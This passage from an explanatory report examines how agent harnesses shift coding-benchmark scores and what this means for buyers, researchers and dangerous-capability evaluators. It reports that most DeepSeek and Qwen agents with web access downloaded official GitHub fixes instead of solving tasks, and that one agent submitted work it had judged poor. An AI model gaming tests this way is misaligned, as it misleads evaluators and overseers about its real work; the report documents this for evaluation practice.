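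SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a generic harness, with the same configuration. A version number records changes to the setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes tests with a similarly simple prompt.

Identical conditions can still favor one model. The Bash Only leaderboard sets the temperature to zero for every model that allows it, but that setting sharply lowered one agent's score in the experiment by Bjarnason's team. Similarly, Grok had trouble with a combined viewing and editing tool.

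A test can also run each model in both its native harness and a shared one. Terminal-Bench did this to choose difficult tasks for a collection called Harbor-Index. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every task three times in each harness, and a task stayed in the collection only if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded. With a single harness, a task might have looked hard only because the harness handled it badly.

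### The reversed ranking in Ramp's tests

Ramp's results, which micjm reproduces, show how much the choice of design can matter. The last row below gives each model's higher score, which amounts to a small search for the best harness.

| | GPT-6.1 Terra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native harness | 70.4% | 67.8% | Terra leads by 2.6 points |
| Generic harness | 60.6% | 71.2% | Opus leads by 10.6 points |
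| Better of the two | 70.4% | 71.2% | Opus leads by 0.8 points |

The standard error estimated earlier is about 3 points, so only the 10.6-point lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. The two models are therefore nearly tied in their native harnesses, but Opus 5.5 is well ahead when both have only a command line.

Buyers who will use each model in its developer's own product should treat the two as about equal on work like Ramp's, and choose based on price, speed or a trial on their own tasks. Buyers who plan to connect a model to a simple in-house harness have good reason to prefer Opus 5.5.

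A researcher can conclude that Opus 5.5 does better with a command line alone, but not that it is the more capable model, because Terra scored almost 10 points higher with other tools. Explaining the difference would take further tests, such as running each model in the other's native harness and turning off parts of the harness one at a time.

A safety evaluator wants to know the most each model can do, so the relevant score is each model's higher one, 70.4% for Terra and 71.2% for Opus 5.5. Both are rough lower bounds, since an untried harness might do better. The generic test alone would have understated Terra's score by about 10 points.

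Complete reversals may be uncommon. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) that covered 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the models in much the same order. Reversals are most likely between models whose scores are already close, which are also the hardest for buyers to choose between.

### Small differences in controlled comparisons

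Vats and Golev, whose cost comparison came up earlier, randomly chose their 50 tasks from eight categories of the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark before running anything. Both models then tried every task once in each of the three harnesses, with a 15-minute limit per attempt. The token figures below include failed attempts, so they show the total tokens used per solved task.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
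|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For a given model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, runs from 0 to 18 points, and the intervals for the smaller gaps all include zero. So the study found no clear differences in success, but it was too small to rule out fairly large ones. A separate breakdown in the paper lists slightly fewer solved tasks, including 17 instead of 19 for Goose with MiniMax. Those counts would widen the largest gap to 10 points.

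The 40-fold difference in tokens is somewhat doubtful. The harnesses took similar numbers of turns, so the difference has to come from the amount of text per turn. With Qwen, the figures work out to about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode and only 750 for Goose, which is very little for a harness that resends the conversation each time. Even the tiny mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. Goose also reports its tokens differently from the other two, and its count probably leaves out much of what it sent. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because Goose does report a total. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which report their tokens the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

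In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13% of outcomes, while switching the model changed 26%.

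No harness led consistently across the seven models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Costs varied more, but by much less than a factor of 40. At list prices, which are lower for cached text, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest for Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash.

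*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) also found small average differences between harnesses on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in LangChain's Deep Agents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in Deep Agents. But the small difference for Opus may be the result of two larger, opposite ones. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on tasks in existing codebases and 23.7 points ahead on programming contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test.

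### Why other reports find large effects

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* that the same model's score can vary by more than 20 points between harnesses. *How good is your harness?* used a statistical method to separate the effects of the model and the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, and found that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. These results can be compatible with the small differences above for several reasons.

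A harness can score badly because it is poorly connected to the test. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A missing tool can have a similar effect. The newsletter AI Realist describes a test in which adding a single file-editing tool almost doubled a score, to 50.7%. In Liu and Han's tests, however, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness, so the newsletter goes too far when it concludes that the model hardly matters in such evaluations.

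Public leaderboards also let teams tune a harness to the tasks that determine its score, as LangChain did. Controlled studies usually test harnesses without this tuning, and Vats and Golev also gave all three of the harnesses they compared nearly the same system prompt. The system prompt is one of the main places where harnesses keep their corrections, so the study may understate how much the harnesses differ in ordinary use.

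Some of the smaller differences claimed between harnesses are due to chance. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 tasks with three harnesses. In one run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. In the other, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another.

Some large harness effects are real but specific to a particular model and task. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses. Liu and Han traced much of this gap to responses that hit a length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the gain was not quite statistically significant. A recovery step like Claude Code's adds several points for a model that writes very long responses, but almost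 nothing for one that doesn't.

Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compiles larger differences from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce scientific results from the original code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.8 points higher with Claude Code than with a general harness from Princeton, Sonnet 4.5 scored 24.4 points higher, and Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher. The Opus gain is 16 of 45 tasks, which is too large to be luck. Synopticon infers that newer Claude models get more from Claude Code, but with so few tasks the differences between the three gains could be due to chance. It is also unclear from the figures whether Claude Code was unusually good for this work or the Princeton harness unusually poor.

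Two competent harnesses with the tools a task needs will therefore usually get similar average scores. The exceptions are hard to predict from the harness alone, so buyers and evaluators have to test the specific combination of model and harness they care about.

### Tests of dangerous capability

Governments, AI companies and independent groups test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. If the harness used in the test is weak, a capable model may fail and appear safe. Someone who later builds a better harness could then get the model to do what it failed to do in the test.

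This error can be large. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation (effort to bring out a model's abilities) and 62.2% with more.

A harness tuned for an older model can also hold back a newer one, as the fixed to-do list in Claude Code did. An evaluator who reuses last year's harness should try the new model without the corrections written for the old one. Evaluators should also look at restrictions such as permission rules. A rule that blocks a step lowers the score, but anyone with direct access to the model can leave the rule out.

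METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has compared simple harnesses with commercial products. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. METR usually uses two general harnesses, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe, which has the model propose several actions before each step, compare them and carry out the best.

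METR (February 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled the data to estimate uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and raising it to 32 million barely changed the model's result in Claude Code.

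Behavior in the traces may explain why the products did no better. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to uncheck items on a list. Both products were designed mostly for people who check in on the agent, but METR's tests run unattended.

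This comparison gives good reason not to assume that a commercial harness reveals more of a model's ability than a simple one, but it covers only two models, both now old. METR also acknowledges that its connections to the two products were rough and that GPT-5-Codex might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the harness could have a sizable effect that the estimate would not show.

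METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure similar to the search for the best harness within a budget. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a harness such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. To avoid tuning the harness to the scored tasks, they then run the agent on a separate, larger set, six times per task. Afterwards, they check whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough tokens.

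According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original study and less on the others, and it treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds. Some of the apparent improvement from one model to the next could therefore come from extra tuning.

Developers can help outside testers avoid a weak setup. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for third-party assessors on setting up the Codex harness. Such a guide lowers the risk of technical mistakes, but a tester who uses only the developer's setup depends on the company it is assessing. Checking the results with a second harness would reduce that dependence.

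The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect, free evaluation software that METR also uses and that includes a basic ReAct agent. The institute also repeats difficult tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. At that rate, a single attempt would have missed the full attack 70% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the best attempt matters as much as the average.

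Epoch AI's simple setup makes models easier to compare over time, but a low score in it would be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### What to disclose with a score

Vats and Golev recommend that leaderboards rank pairs of models and harnesses, and report tokens and waiting time as well as success. A reader needs somewhat more than that to judge what a score means:

- **Model and harness versions.** Include the reasoning setting and any adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.
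- **Reminders, checks and recovery steps.** State which ones were on, and whether they were built for this model or an earlier one.
- **Retries.** Say which failures led to another attempt. Starace's software reran attempts that had crashed but never ones that had given a wrong answer. Retrying wrong answers would have raised the scores.
- **Token, time and turn limits.** Explain how the grader treated unfinished work. In Arjmandi's tests, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a correct solution.
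- **Tuning effort.** Give the hours or money spent on each model, and say whether the tuning used any of the scored tasks.
- **Repeated runs.** Report the number of runs and how much they varied, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt. A comparison of harnesses should include a rerun of the same harness.
- **Internet access and checks for cheating.** When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the agents' access to the internet.
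- **Cost.** Count cached and uncached tokens separately, and say how each harness reports them.
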